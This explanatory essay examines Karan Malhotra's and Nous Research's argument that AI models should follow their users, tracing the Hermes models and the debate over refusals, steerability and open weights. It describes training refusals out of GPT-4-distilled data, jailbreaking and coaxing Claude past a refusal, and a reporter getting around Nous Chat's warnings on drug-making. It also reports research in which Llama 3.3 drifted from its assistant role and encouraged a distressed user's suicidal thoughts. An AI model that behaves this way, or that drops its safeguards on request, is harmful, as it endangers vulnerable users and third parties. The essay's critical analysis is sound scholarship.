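# Karan Malhotra's case that AI models should be aligned to their users

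## Karan Malhotra, Nous Research and the question of whom a model should follow

Karan Malhotra, a co-founder of the AI company Nous Research, argues that AI models should be aligned to their users, meaning that a model's behaviour should match the intentions or values of the person using it. He thinks users should be able to steer the model, and that no company should decide for everyone what a model may say.

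Malhotra has made this case in pieces, across a few talks and interviews, and the most direct wording comes from unsigned Nous documents. Ollama's *Hermes 3*, a catalogue page for people who run models on their own computers, describes the ethos of Nous's Hermes models as "aligning LLMs to the user" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots). When Nous Research announced Hermes 4 in 2025, it called its models "user-aligned", meaning that they follow the person using them instead of rules fixed by their maker, and "neutrally aligned", meaning that they should have no built-in moral or political stance. The quality Nous advertises most is steerability, meaning how far instructions can change a model's behaviour in the way the user wants.

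### From volunteers to a company

Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reported Malhotra's account of the founding of Nous Research. In 2022 a group of volunteers met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter and began modifying existing models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. They released their versions under the name Hermes.

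Malhotra had told the story at more length in *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs* (2024), an episode of the Practical AI podcast. Malhotra started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that anyone could download, and retrained it to write like Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. But OpenAI did not release its successor, GPT-3, for download, and hobbyists wondered how to keep the level of customisation they were used to. So the grievance seems to have begun when they lost the ability to alter a model, before anyone complained about what models declined to say.

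Researchers at Stanford had trained Llama on answers written by an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, and Malhotra thought that answers from the stronger GPT-4 would work better. A developer who goes by Teknium happened to be collecting GPT-4 answers already. The two pooled their data, tried it on an existing Llama variant and then on plain Llama, and released the result as the first Hermes under the name Nous, from the Greek for intellect. According to Malhotra, the organisation consisted of only the two of them when strangers asked to join. It grew to about forty people on a private Discord server.

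Wikipedia's *Nous Research* dates the group's informal start to 2022 and its formal founding by Malhotra, Teknium, Shivani Mitra and Jeffrey Quesnelle to 2023. Meta released Llama in February 2023, so the 2022 date can only refer to the loose group that existed before the first Hermes model.

Sources disagree about Malhotra's job. The introduction to Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), a podcast from that April, describes Malhotra as CEO. The Wikipedia entry, with references from April 2025, lists Quesnelle as CEO and Malhotra as head of behaviour. Yang's *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself* (2026) refers to Malhotra only as "co-founder". Nous Research may have changed CEOs, or the podcast may have been wrong.

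### Where the limits on a chat model sit

A chat model has several layers, and different people control them, so whether a company decides what the model may say depends on the layer.

The bottom layer is the base model, which is trained only to continue text. In a 2024 talk, which appears at greater length in Latent Space's *This World Does Not Exist*, Malhotra explained that a base model given a run of tweets will probably produce more tweets, and one given forum posts will produce more forum posts. It has no fixed manner and no settled habit of refusing anything. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

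Post-training gives the base model its manner, skills and refusals. Developers usually start by training it on example instructions paired with good answers. Many then add preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developers push the model towards the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate scoring model on the comparisons, then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. If the preferred answer to some kind of request is a polite refusal, training adjusts the model's weights so that it politely refuses such requests.

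The system prompt is the layer above the weights, and contains the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The sample in Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* is "You are Hermes 4. Be concise and helpful." A company can put pages of rules in the same place. The outermost layer consists of filters, separate programs that screen the request or the reply. Some can work piece by piece while the model is still writing, as Latent Space noted in an episode about the company Goodfire.

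A guardrail is a restriction at any of these layers. In its *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), Nous favoured placing guardrails in the surrounding system rather than in the model itself.

The table compares a closed lab, which keeps its models' weights private and offers the models only through its own service, with open weights, which anyone can download, run and change.

| Layer | Closed model on the company's service | Open weights on the user's own machine |
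|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company picks the training text; the user cannot alter the result | The original maker picks the training text; the user can train further on top |
| Post-training | The company decides; some companies sell limited retraining on their own terms | The publisher decides first; anyone with data and hardware can retrain |
| System prompt | The company writes it in its own app; developers who pay for direct access can often write their own | The user writes it |
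| Filters | The company runs them | The user decides whether to run any |

The right-hand column slightly overstates how much control an ordinary user has. Running a model takes few resources: Willison (2024) gave instructions for a Hermes 3 model that is a 4.58-gigabyte download. Retraining one takes far more. According to the model card (the description published with a model) in Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13B GPTQ*, training the first Hermes took more than fifty hours on a machine with eight data-centre chips, and a sponsor supplied the computing power. Most people who download open weights are therefore choosing among models that other people have post-trained. If they use an open model through somebody else's website, whoever runs the site controls the system prompt and the filters.

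### A refused speech

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a speech in which a prison commandant humiliates an inmate, and gets a message saying it cannot help with that. The message looks much the same whatever its source, but the remedy depends on the source.

Perhaps the model wrote the speech and a filter withheld it. A reply that starts to appear and then vanishes is a fair sign of this. In the company's app, the novelist can do little except reword the request or go elsewhere. If the novelist runs the model at home, there is no filter unless the novelist installs one.

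The system prompt may instead be responsible. The novelist may be using a writing app for schools, whose operator has told the model to keep everything suitable for children. The same model might write the speech under other instructions, and trying them does not require open weights. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the alignment researcher known as Davidad recommends a service called OpenRouter for reaching models without their default system prompts. Malhotra's 2024 WorldSim demonstration also ran on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, with Malhotra's own system prompt in place of the one Anthropic had published.

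If the model still refuses with an empty system prompt and no filter, the refusal probably comes from post-training. With a closed model, the novelist can explain the context or try a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the training. With open weights, the novelist can download a version trained differently, such as Hermes, which was meant to meet this need.

The base model can also fail the novelist, though without refusing. If its makers removed most cruelty from the training text, the commandant will be a flat character. No instruction will fix that, but further training on suitable novels might.

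Open weights therefore matter most when refusals come from post-training. If the problem is a bad system prompt, developer access to a closed model may work just as well, as long as the company keeps selling it.

### Aligned to whom

The commandant's speech also shows the difference between three meanings of "aligned". A model aligned to its user writes the speech. A model aligned to its maker's policy writes it only if the policy allows degrading language, which a cautious company may forbid even in fiction. A model aligned to people at large should do whatever is best for everyone the answer affects, and it is hard to see whom a villain's speech in a novel would hurt. A company that blocks the speech therefore serves neither the user nor the public.

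If the villain is instead a poisoner and the novelist wants the speech to include a working recipe, the user-aligned model still writes it. The novelist's motives are as innocent as before, but the public now has a strong interest in a refusal because a reader could follow the recipe. Here the company's rule protects people who are not in the conversation.

An early version of GPT-4 behaved this way. Nathan Labenz, who probed GPT-4 for faults, described that version as "totally amoral" in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. It did whatever the user asked, and it answered when asked how to kill as many people as possible. This is user alignment in its plainest form, and a defence of user alignment has to deal with this request as well as with the commandant. One could argue that such requests are rare, that the information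 is available anyway, or that filters and the law are better places to stop the harm. These are empirical claims that could be false, and none of them follows from the user's right to steer the model.

Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, rejects the framing of alignment as a question of whom a model should follow. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, he objects to treating alignment as steering, because something that must accept steering and cannot steer back is a tool if it is a machine and a slave if it is a being. He would rather have a system that cares about people. His objection depends on whether models are beings, and if it holds, it applies to steering by users as much as by companies.

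### What Malhotra said on Practical AI

In the Practical AI interview that Daniel Whitenack and Chris Benson released on 6 February 2024, Malhotra connected refusals to training data. Malhotra's circle had laptops and gaming cards, and wanted small models that could compete with enormous ones. They used distillation, which meant they had a large model write compact answers, then trained a small model on them. Malhotra compared this to an engineer with fifteen years of study passing on the essential tips to a beginner. Each example contained an instruction, usually an accompanying question, and an answer. For Hermes, GPT-4 wrote the answers. Malhotra recalled, with some uncertainty, that the first Hermes used 50,000 to 100,000 examples, but Nous's model card gives more than 300,000.

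Distillation also offered a way round OpenAI's refusals. Malhotra said the aim was to take the good parts of GPT-4 and "make it uncensored", keeping the understanding without all of the RLHF that made it safe in OpenAI's sense. The user would get a model with "more freedom of thought" on topics that OpenAI might reject. This can work because the small model learns only from the text it is trained on. It learns to refuse as GPT-4 does only if that text contains refusals, and a developer can delete those.

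Malhotra did not describe the deletions, but the model card for *OpenHermes-13B*, a related model that Malhotra credited to Teknium, describes filtering out OpenAI refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" answers. The card for the first Hermes, with Teknium and Karan4D (Malhotra's online name) as leads, advertised an "absence of OpenAI censorship mechanisms".

Removing a model's refusals does not remove everything else a company has trained into it. Malhotra gave an example, without drawing this lesson from it, when saying it was fine for Nous's model to claim that OpenAI had made it, since Nous was open about training on GPT outputs. If the model picked up OpenAI's name from those outputs, it may well have picked up some of GPT's judgements too. That makes it harder to call a distilled model neutral, though it is less of an objection to calling the model obliging.

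Malhotra did not object to preference training itself. Malhotra said RLHF and DPO let a developer "enable rejections or create censorship", or give a model some general attitude. Nous had just used DPO on a Hermes model, and people seemed to prefer the result. Malhotra also recommended what Nous called activations hacking, which changes a model's internal numbers as it runs, for example to make it terser or less political. In Malhotra's tests this was much harder to get around than a system prompt, whereas anyone with the right words could jailbreak even the most restricted closed models of the time. But a control that resists jailbreaks serves whoever runs the model, so a novelist at home could use it to keep the commandant in character, and a company could use it to stop the model from playing the commandant.

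Benson asked whether Nous worried about other companies' licences. Malhotra replied that Nous gave its models away and did not plan to profit from GPT-4's outputs, out of respect for OpenAI's terms. Malhotra doubted that a company would sue over the use of its models' outputs, because it might have to disclose its own use of copyrighted training data, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. Hermes was meant to free users from a closed lab's decisions, but it had learned from GPT-4's outputs, and Malhotra said it would not exist without OpenAI and Meta.

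Later Hermes documents are evidence of what Nous Research thinks, but only indirectly of what Malhotra thinks. By early 2024 Malhotra had not worked on the series since the first model, and called it Teknium's "baby". The credits in *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, the follow-up built on Llama 2, are consistent with this, as they name Teknium and Emozilla (Quesnelle).

The other limit is that neither host asked about misuse and Malhotra did not raise it, although he wanted everyone to have access to language models and described Nous's priorities as "take the power back, run the model yourself, do everything at home". The word "alignment" came up only once in the conversation, in the name of another group of developers.

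## 2024: the assistant as an imposed character, and Hermes 3

In spring 2024 Malhotra demonstrated WorldSim at the San Francisco office of Replicate, a company that runs AI models for developers. WorldSim is a system prompt that makes Anthropic's Claude 3 imitate a computer terminal. The user types commands, many of them made up, and Claude describes the universe, company or person that the commands would create. Malhotra explained why this worked by describing what a chat model is, and that explanation is the closest thing to a theory behind Malhotra's case.

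### The assistant and the weights

In the talk, which Latent Space published, Malhotra began with the base model, which continues whatever kind of text it is given. A large model trained on code, tweets and video transcripts also learns regularities of the world, such as that a bouncy ball bounces and floats on water. Malhotra called this a model of the world, and described the model's output as a simulation of an imagined world.

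In post-training, the developer in effect tells the model that it is an assistant and should always behave as one, and adds markers to show where the assistant's turn ends and the user's begins. Malhotra concluded that "the assistant isn't the weights". The weights can produce many characters, and the assistant is one that they have "drummed up". He offered this as an opinion and credited other people with inspiring it.

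Malhotra did not say what this means for refusals, but the implication is fairly clear. If the assistant is a character, refusing is one of its habits, and the company that shaped the character chose that habit. A user who asks for a different character is asking for one the model could already play.

The last step of the argument is about how firmly training holds a model to the assistant character. Malhotra said that OpenAI's chat models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, had been through so much RLHF that they were hard to steer without ordering them around, tricking them, lying to them or being unkind. Malhotra found Claude 3 easier to steer, though it was also a chat model from a closed lab. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, and Malhotra thought this allowed the model to question those principles when prompted to. A user could "kindly coax" Claude into making the assistant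 character less prominent.

Malhotra also thought that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, saw the assistant in the same way. She had posted Claude's system prompt, which describes "the assistant" in the third person instead of addressing the model as "you". Malhotra took this to mean that Askell was speaking to one entity inside a larger simulator. The choice of pronoun is weak evidence for that, although Anthropic researchers later published a similar view.

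So Malhotra was objecting to a way of training, and did not blame every closed lab equally for it. Other WorldSim users seem to have agreed, since Latent Space reported that they found Claude 3 "less nerfed" (less weakened) than GPT-4 Turbo. But the difference was one of degree, as Malhotra also spoke of a model "traumatized into just being the assistant all the time", apparently meaning Claude. During the demonstration, Claude refused a joke request about a made-up Twitter account. After a show of hands from the audience, Malhotra talked it out of refusing, which was not obviously kinder than the treatment Malhotra said GPT-4 required.

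### Later evidence for the theory

Two years later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, described chat models in much the same terms in *The Persona Selection Model*. They proposed that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They did not claim the idea was original and traced it to writers from 2022 onwards, so Malhotra was probably passing on a view already in circulation. In a version for general readers, Anthropic told users that they are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

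In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal numbers as it played 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from helpful professional ones, such as reviewer and consultant, to theatrical or fantastical ones, such as bard and ghost. The default assistant sat close to the professional end. When the researchers pushed a model away from that end, it became more likely to take on another identity completely. They found nearly the same pattern in the base version of one of the models, which suggests that post-training selects a character from material already there. They concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to that character.

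This fits Malhotra's picture well, but it also gives a reason to want the tether. Lu and colleagues ran a conversation between Llama 3.3 and a simulated user in emotional distress. The model drifted away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its internal numbers within their usual range reduced the problem. Unlike a novelist who swaps the assistant for a prison commandant, this user had not chosen to replace the character that would have been careful.

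Taken literally, "the assistant isn't the weights" also goes too far. Post-training changes the weights, and some of the changes show up even when the assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a maths problem and a plainly harmful task. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variations of the test, the base model typically wrote each result about equally often. They also found that post-trained models resist writing certain extremely harmful material even outside a conversation with an assistant.

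Other results in the same article support Malhotra. When the researchers typed a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it came from a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. The assistant character probably explains most of a chat model's manner, but a few refusals seem not to depend on it.

In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested something close to Malhotra's claim that heavy training makes a model hard to steer. They showed models several examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and measured how well the models predicted the next answer. A model that falls back on its default answers does badly on this test. The researchers compared base models from three families with the chat versions their makers had released. Chat training significantly lowered accuracy in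 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It improved scores on tests of general ability more often than it lowered them, so the chat models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

The size of the effect depended on which company had trained the model. On a finer measure, the probability a model gave to the right answer, chat training made Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen worse in all 50 comparisons, but made Meta's Llama worse in only 11 of 25. Sorensen and colleagues also devised a post-training method that uses data in which many different answers are valid. Models trained this way largely matched the base models, so post-training does not have to make a model less adaptable. These results agree with Malhotra's view that companies differ, but the researchers did not test GPT-4 or Claude, and adapting to examples is different from agreeing to a request. Malhotra's contrast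 between those two models still rests on the experience of Malhotra and other WorldSim users.

### Hermes 3

Nous and the cloud company Lambda launched Hermes 3, a model that put a similar idea into practice, on 15 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024). Teknium, Quesnelle and Chen Guang wrote the *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, and the launch post has no byline, so both are evidence of what Nous thought rather than statements by Malhotra himself.

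Nous made Hermes 3 by training the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It removed refusals from the training examples, and the remaining examples pushed the model to follow the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly. If the system prompt describes a world view, Hermes is supposed to answer from that view. Nous also tried preference training and kept it only for the smallest model. Malhotra had blamed this kind of training for GPT-4's stiffness, but Nous dropped it from the two larger models because it barely improved their scores, not on principle.

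In the launch post, Nous Research complained that many closed models refuse simple questions or "hallucinate an authority's form of morality", and said it was "impossible" to nudge such models towards an individual's needs. That is harsher than anything in Malhotra's talk and hard to reconcile with it, since Malhotra had spent the talk nudging Claude. Teknium gave the clearest statement of whom the model should follow. In Lambda's announcement, as quoted by VentureBeat, Teknium described the goal as a model that "aligns with you, the user—not some corporation or higher authority".

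Hermes 3 was trained to follow instructions exactly, but Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 scored higher at every size when Nous ran IFEval, a test of following instructions. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

| Model size | Hermes 3, IFEval score | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights | 84.87 | 87.09 |
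| 70 billion weights | 81.21 | 87.25 |
| 8 billion weights | 62.25 | 80.15 |

This weakens Nous's case but does not refute it. Counting words is a poor test of whether a model will play a cruel commandant and stay in character, which is where one would expect Hermes to stand out. But the 2024 report gives only sample outputs for that kind of steerability, not scores, and Nous did not publish a count of refusals until 2025.

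### Hermes with no instructions

Hermes is post-trained too, so its makers also chose a character for it. In their report, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang say that base models are hard for the average user to control, and that training a model to adopt the persona of a helpful assistant makes it steerable. Malhotra's complaint was almost the reverse. The two views are compatible if some of this training makes a model easier to steer and a lot of it makes the model harder to steer, which is roughly what Malhotra's preference for Claude over GPT-4 implies.

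Hermes 3's behaviour without a system prompt gives some idea of the character Nous chose. When Nous left the system prompt blank and asked the largest model who it was, it replied that it did not know who or where it was and could remember nothing. The reply included stage directions between asterisks, in the style of online role-play. Nous named the behaviour "Amnesia Mode" and first announced that it occurred only in the 405-billion-parameter model, suggesting that something new emerged at that scale. Users then reproduced the behaviour in the smaller models, though less often as model size decreased, and Nous corrected its announcement.

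Nous did not explain the cause. It had trained the model to take its identity from the system prompt, and about 6% of the training text was role-play, so when the model was given no identity, it may have improvised a character without one. This explanation is fairly ordinary, but nobody seems to have tested it.

An amnesiac is still a character, and no user had asked for one. Hermes's default behavior depends on the training examples Nous picked, just as GPT-4's manner depends on choices OpenAI made. "Neutrally aligned" therefore cannot mean that the makers had no influence on the model.

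A better defence is that every model needs some default, and what matters is how easily the user can replace it. One sentence in the system prompt can replace Hermes's confusion with a helpful assistant or a pirate. On this view, Nous did no harm by choosing a character, because users don't have to keep it. This defence works well for tone, opinions and fictional roles, but less well for Hermes's readiness to do as it is told, which Nous also trained into the model and which affects people who never typed a prompt.

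### Guardrails outside the model

Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang would protect those people by placing guardrails at "the larger system levels". They argue that language models have "very limited direct agency" and gain power over the outside world only through the systems that people build with them. They warn that restrictions inside the model can cut off whole lines of thinking in advance, and write that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime".

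This is a sensible division of labour when somebody competent runs the system. The operator of a writing app for schools knows its pupils better than the model's maker does, and can block what is unsuitable for them while a publisher of crime novels uses the same model without the block. But downloaded weights come with no surrounding system, and a user who wants a working poison recipe has no reason to build one. The point about agency does not help much either, because a person can act on a recipe and do harm even if the model only produces text. The argument also weakens as models gain tools, and the same report advertises Hermes's ability to call outside programs and carry out plans.

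Most users cannot retrain a model themselves, so refusals in open weights stop some of them until somebody publishes a version without refusals. Nous could reply that this protects nobody for long, since somebody will train the refusals away. That reply has some merit, but Nous is one of the groups that publish such versions, so it is partly responsible for how weak the refusals are.

### Nous runs the system itself

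In November 2024, Nous opened its own chat website, Nous Chat, which offered the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 3 in a browser. Nous Research's list of releases calls the site Hermes Chat and dates it to 8 November. Until then, VentureBeat reported, users had to run Hermes on their own machines or go through partner sites. Nous now controlled the system around the model and could put guardrails there, where it had said in its report that they belonged.

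VentureBeat's reporter found what looked like guardrails on sensitive subjects, including making illegal drugs, and asked Nous about them. Shivani Mitra, a co-founder, replied that Nous had not modified the model. Mitra wrote that the sentences the reporter had seen were part of the model's original system prompt and acted as "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails". The reporter then got around the warnings and obtained most of what they discouraged. Other people had already bypassed them completely.

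These were one journalist's brief tests, and they don't measure how often the warnings worked on ordinary users. The warnings' failure shows how little protection Nous chose to install when the decision was its own. It doesn't prove that system-level guardrails must fail, because by Mitra's account Nous had never meant the warnings to stop anyone determined. Limits set in a system prompt are weak, particularly in a model trained to give users what they ask for.

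Malhotra had recommended a firmer method, activations hacking, on Practical AI that February. Nous could have used it on its own website without changing the downloadable Hermes.

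## 2025: counting refusals, and open weights as the means of user control

Nous first measured refusals in August 2025, with Hermes 4. Malhotra is listed last of the nine names on Teknium, Jin and colleagues' *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). Malhotra was not listed on the Hermes 3 report, so the newer paper is better evidence of Malhotra's views, though an outsider can't tell which sentences Malhotra wrote. Nous again built the two larger versions on Meta's Llama 3.1, and built a 14-billion-parameter version on Alibaba's Qwen3. The models can answer immediately or write out their reasoning first, and Nous scored the two modes separately.

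### RefusalBench

Teknium and colleagues listed 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. They wrote 166 prompts by hand, about five per category, and averaged each model's results over five runs. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which answers were refusals.

In 29 of the categories, a model scores by not refusing. The researchers reversed the scoring to reward refusals in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The overall score is in effect the percentage of prompts on which the model did what Nous thought it should.

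The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1% with reasoning and 43.2% without it. xAI's Grok 4 came close to the higher score with 51.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.67%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17%, and GPT-5 scored 11.34%. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nous started from, scored 21.7%, so the gap between it and Hermes comes from post-training. That fits Malhotra's view that refusals are mostly something a developer adds.

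Nous later published the scores under the label "% of Questions Answered", which is wrong because of the three reversed categories. Suppose that 16 of the 166 prompts fall in those categories. A model that answers 95 of the other prompts and also answers all 16 of these scores 57%. So does a model that answers 79 of the others and refuses all 16. One would want to know which of them a teenager was using. An earlier test of excessive refusal, *OR-Bench* (2024), keeps toxic prompts in a separate set, which makes this easier to see. (The unrelated *RefusalBench* (2025) is about when a model should decline to answer from the documents in front of it.)

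There are two other reasons for caution. First, Nous picked the categories because leading models refuse them, so those models were bound to do badly, and comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with Hermes. Second, Sonnet 4 judged its own answers, although Nous let no model grade itself when it used AI judges to check its training data, in case judges favour their own writing. Such bias probably matters less for spotting refusals than for grading quality.

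By reversing three categories, Nous decided that a good model refuses certain requests whatever the user wants, and Malhotra put his name to that decision. These exceptions leave out a great deal, including the novelist's working poison recipe. But because Nous makes exceptions at all, its dispute with the closed labs is partly about which requests a model should refuse.

Some coverage made Nous sound more absolute than this. In a section heading, VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* attributed to Nous the belief that guardrails are "annoying as hell", but the phrase comes from Tommy Shaughnessy of Delphi Ventures, an investor in Nous, who used it in a thread praising the release. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just launched an API* noted that Nous's models do have some guardrails against harmful output, despite the company's "unrestricted" marketing.

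### Fewer refusals, weaker instruction-following

Sonnet 4 checked only whether a model had refused. If the novelist asks for the commandant's speech, a weak paragraph that ignores half the request counts the same as a good speech.

Nous also ran IFEval, which tests how well models follow checkable instructions and on which Hermes 3 had trailed Meta's models. Here are both scores in reasoning mode, including those for Hermes 4.3, a later 36-billion-parameter model. The Hermes 4.3 scores come from Nous's description on *hermes-4.3-36b*, an LM Studio page for people who run models at home.

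| Model | RefusalBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 78.7 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 90.0 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 91.6 |
| Cogito 70B | 15.3 | 56.2 |

Among the four Hermes models, the ones that score higher on RefusalBench score lower on IFEval. Four models of different sizes can't establish a trade-off, but the two 14B models allow a cleaner comparison because Nous and Alibaba both worked from Qwen3 14B. Nous's version scored 32 points higher on RefusalBench and 17 points lower on IFEval, even though Nous had added training tasks of the kind IFEval uses, such as writing every nth word in French. Cogito 70B is the only rival that scored lower than Hermes on both tests, and it did so only in reasoning mode.

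Without reasoning, Hermes 4.3 reached 74.6% on RefusalBench. Nous Research called this a record for models that haven't been "abliterated" (had the tendency to refuse removed from their weights). It gave the previous best as 59.5%, from Hermes 4 70B, apparently overlooking the 74.3% its own report had given for the 14B model. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the new score as evidence of a model "aligned to the user's values". But the test doesn't take any user's values into account. A user who wanted a cautious model, for a school for example, would not want one with a high score.

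Teknium and colleagues came closer to testing steerability in some informal experiments. They gave several models a system prompt that told them to stop flattering the user. Most became less polite on the surface but reasoned much as before, whereas Hermes 4 also applied the instruction in its written reasoning. The researchers also changed the label that marks the model's turn in the conversation from "assistant" to "me". With a suitable system prompt, Hermes then often wrote in the first person, as a peer, and with fewer disclaimers. This roughly fits Malhotra's 2024 claim that the assistant is only one character the weights can produce. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers described examples from their own model and gave no scores.

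### Measuring whether a model goes where the user points

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured steerability directly. They asked models to rewrite passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses, and measured the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length of each text. Fixed formulas scored each attribute from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The user's goal is another point, which the rewrite should match.

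Suppose the novelist wants the commandant's speech to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Chang and colleagues would compute three numbers:

- Steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the result, here √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.
- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the requested distance. The model fell short by 0.1 out of 0.4, so this is 0.25.
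- Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the sideways movement divided by the total movement, here 0.3 out of 0.42, or about 0.71.

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each request was to change three attributes and leave the fourth alone. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Llama's median orthogonality was 0.718, or roughly 45 degrees off course. A typical rewrite therefore moved about as far sideways as towards the goal, either by altering the attribute the user wanted left alone or by changing the others in the wrong proportions.

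Some of these side effects match patterns in ordinary prose. When the researchers asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the models also made it more formal. Llama's error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A model is therefore likely to make mistakes with a character such as a commandant who has a large vocabulary and a coarse manner, even if it doesn't refuse to write one.

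The models in the main results hardly ever refused. Chang and colleagues removed refusals and other unusable answers before scoring, and these came to at most 6 of the 2,048. They put two OpenAI reasoning models in an appendix because those refused or broke off too often. They did not test Hermes, so it may be more or less steerable than the others. They also measured only surface features of text, which leaves out most of what Malhotra cares about, such as character and point of view. Still, the results show that a model does not become steerable just because it stops refusing.

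The attempted remedies give Malhotra some unexpected support. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, more detailed prompts brought the model closer to the requested amount of change, but the side effects remained severe. Taking the best of four attempts reduced Llama's median error to 0.404, better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1, though this requires generating and measuring all four. The researchers also retrained the model with reinforcement learning on a simpler, two-attribute version of the task. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, although orthogonality did not improve (0.147 before and 0.160 after). Retraining did better than even the best of 128 attempts, and a user can retrain a model this way only with access to the weights.

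### Training on scattered computers

Open weights give a user this access only if somebody publishes good ones. Nous built Hermes 4 on models from Meta and Alibaba, and Hermes 4.3 on one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If such companies stopped publishing weights, Nous would be in the position Malhotra was in when OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself. Training from scratch is expensive, and even post-training the largest Hermes 4 took 71,616 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips, or more than two weeks of continuous work on the 192 chips Nous had.

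In the April 2025 interview with Schwartz, Malhotra said Nous wanted to train models on the idle capacity of computers around the world and pay the owners through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Malhotra wanted people to see this "less as a donation but more as a transaction", and called it the only way to make such a large and democratic training run possible. Malhotra thought open source and crypto had the same ideals, including "treating people as a node in themselves".

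The interview marked a $50 million funding round, nearly all from the crypto investment firm Paradigm. According to Schwartz's anonymous source, the round valued Nous at $1 billion, based on the crypto tokens the company might issue. Earlier investors, including Delphi Ventures, had put in about $20 million. Malhotra conceded that AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift", and said the founders had hesitated to use a blockchain until their research on distributed training worked. By then, though, Nous had a financial as well as a technical interest in using one.

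In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of the data and constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. The exchange needs very fast connections, so companies put the chips in one building. Nous's method, DisTrO, makes the exchange efficient enough to work over the open internet. In Nous's training network, Psyche, the machines send the adjustments directly to each other, and a program on the Solana blockchain tracks the run.

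Nous tried this on Hermes 4.3 by post-training the model twice, once on Psyche and once in the usual way. The Psyche version scored higher on all twelve tests. Distributed training was clearly good enough, but it would be rash to conclude that it is better, because the margins were often small and Nous ran each method only once.

This was still far from treating people as nodes. The run used 24 nodes, all in data centres, and started from ByteDance's finished base model. Schwartz had reported that Nous would at first admit only people with access to data centres, although the method also works on consumer hardware. Using strangers' machines also creates a risk that somebody will send back bad data to spoil the model. Malhotra said the crypto layer discourages this. Blockchains can keep working when some participants are faulty, but Schwartz noted that it was unclear whether Nous could fully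 prevent such sabotage while staying as efficient as a single data centre.

Nous shared the work of training Hermes 4.3, but it chose the training data itself and used the same recipe as for Hermes 4. Somebody who lends a computer to such a run has no more say over what the model will refuse than somebody who downloads it afterwards. Quesnelle, Nous's CEO, seems to want people to have more say than this. According to an AI-generated summary of a podcast interview, TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, he hopes for community-driven governance and thinks users should decide a model's values through system prompts and further training. Both methods work equally well on weights that one company trained in one building, so distributed training helps users mainly by making it more likely that there will be weights to change.

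### The argument over pausing

Malhotra also appeared on the AI Pod podcast in July 2025. According to the episode description, Malhotra argued that pausing AI is unrealistic, so people should build it openly, and that guardrails are brittle and biased. The description may omit reasons and qualifications that Malhotra gave in the episode.

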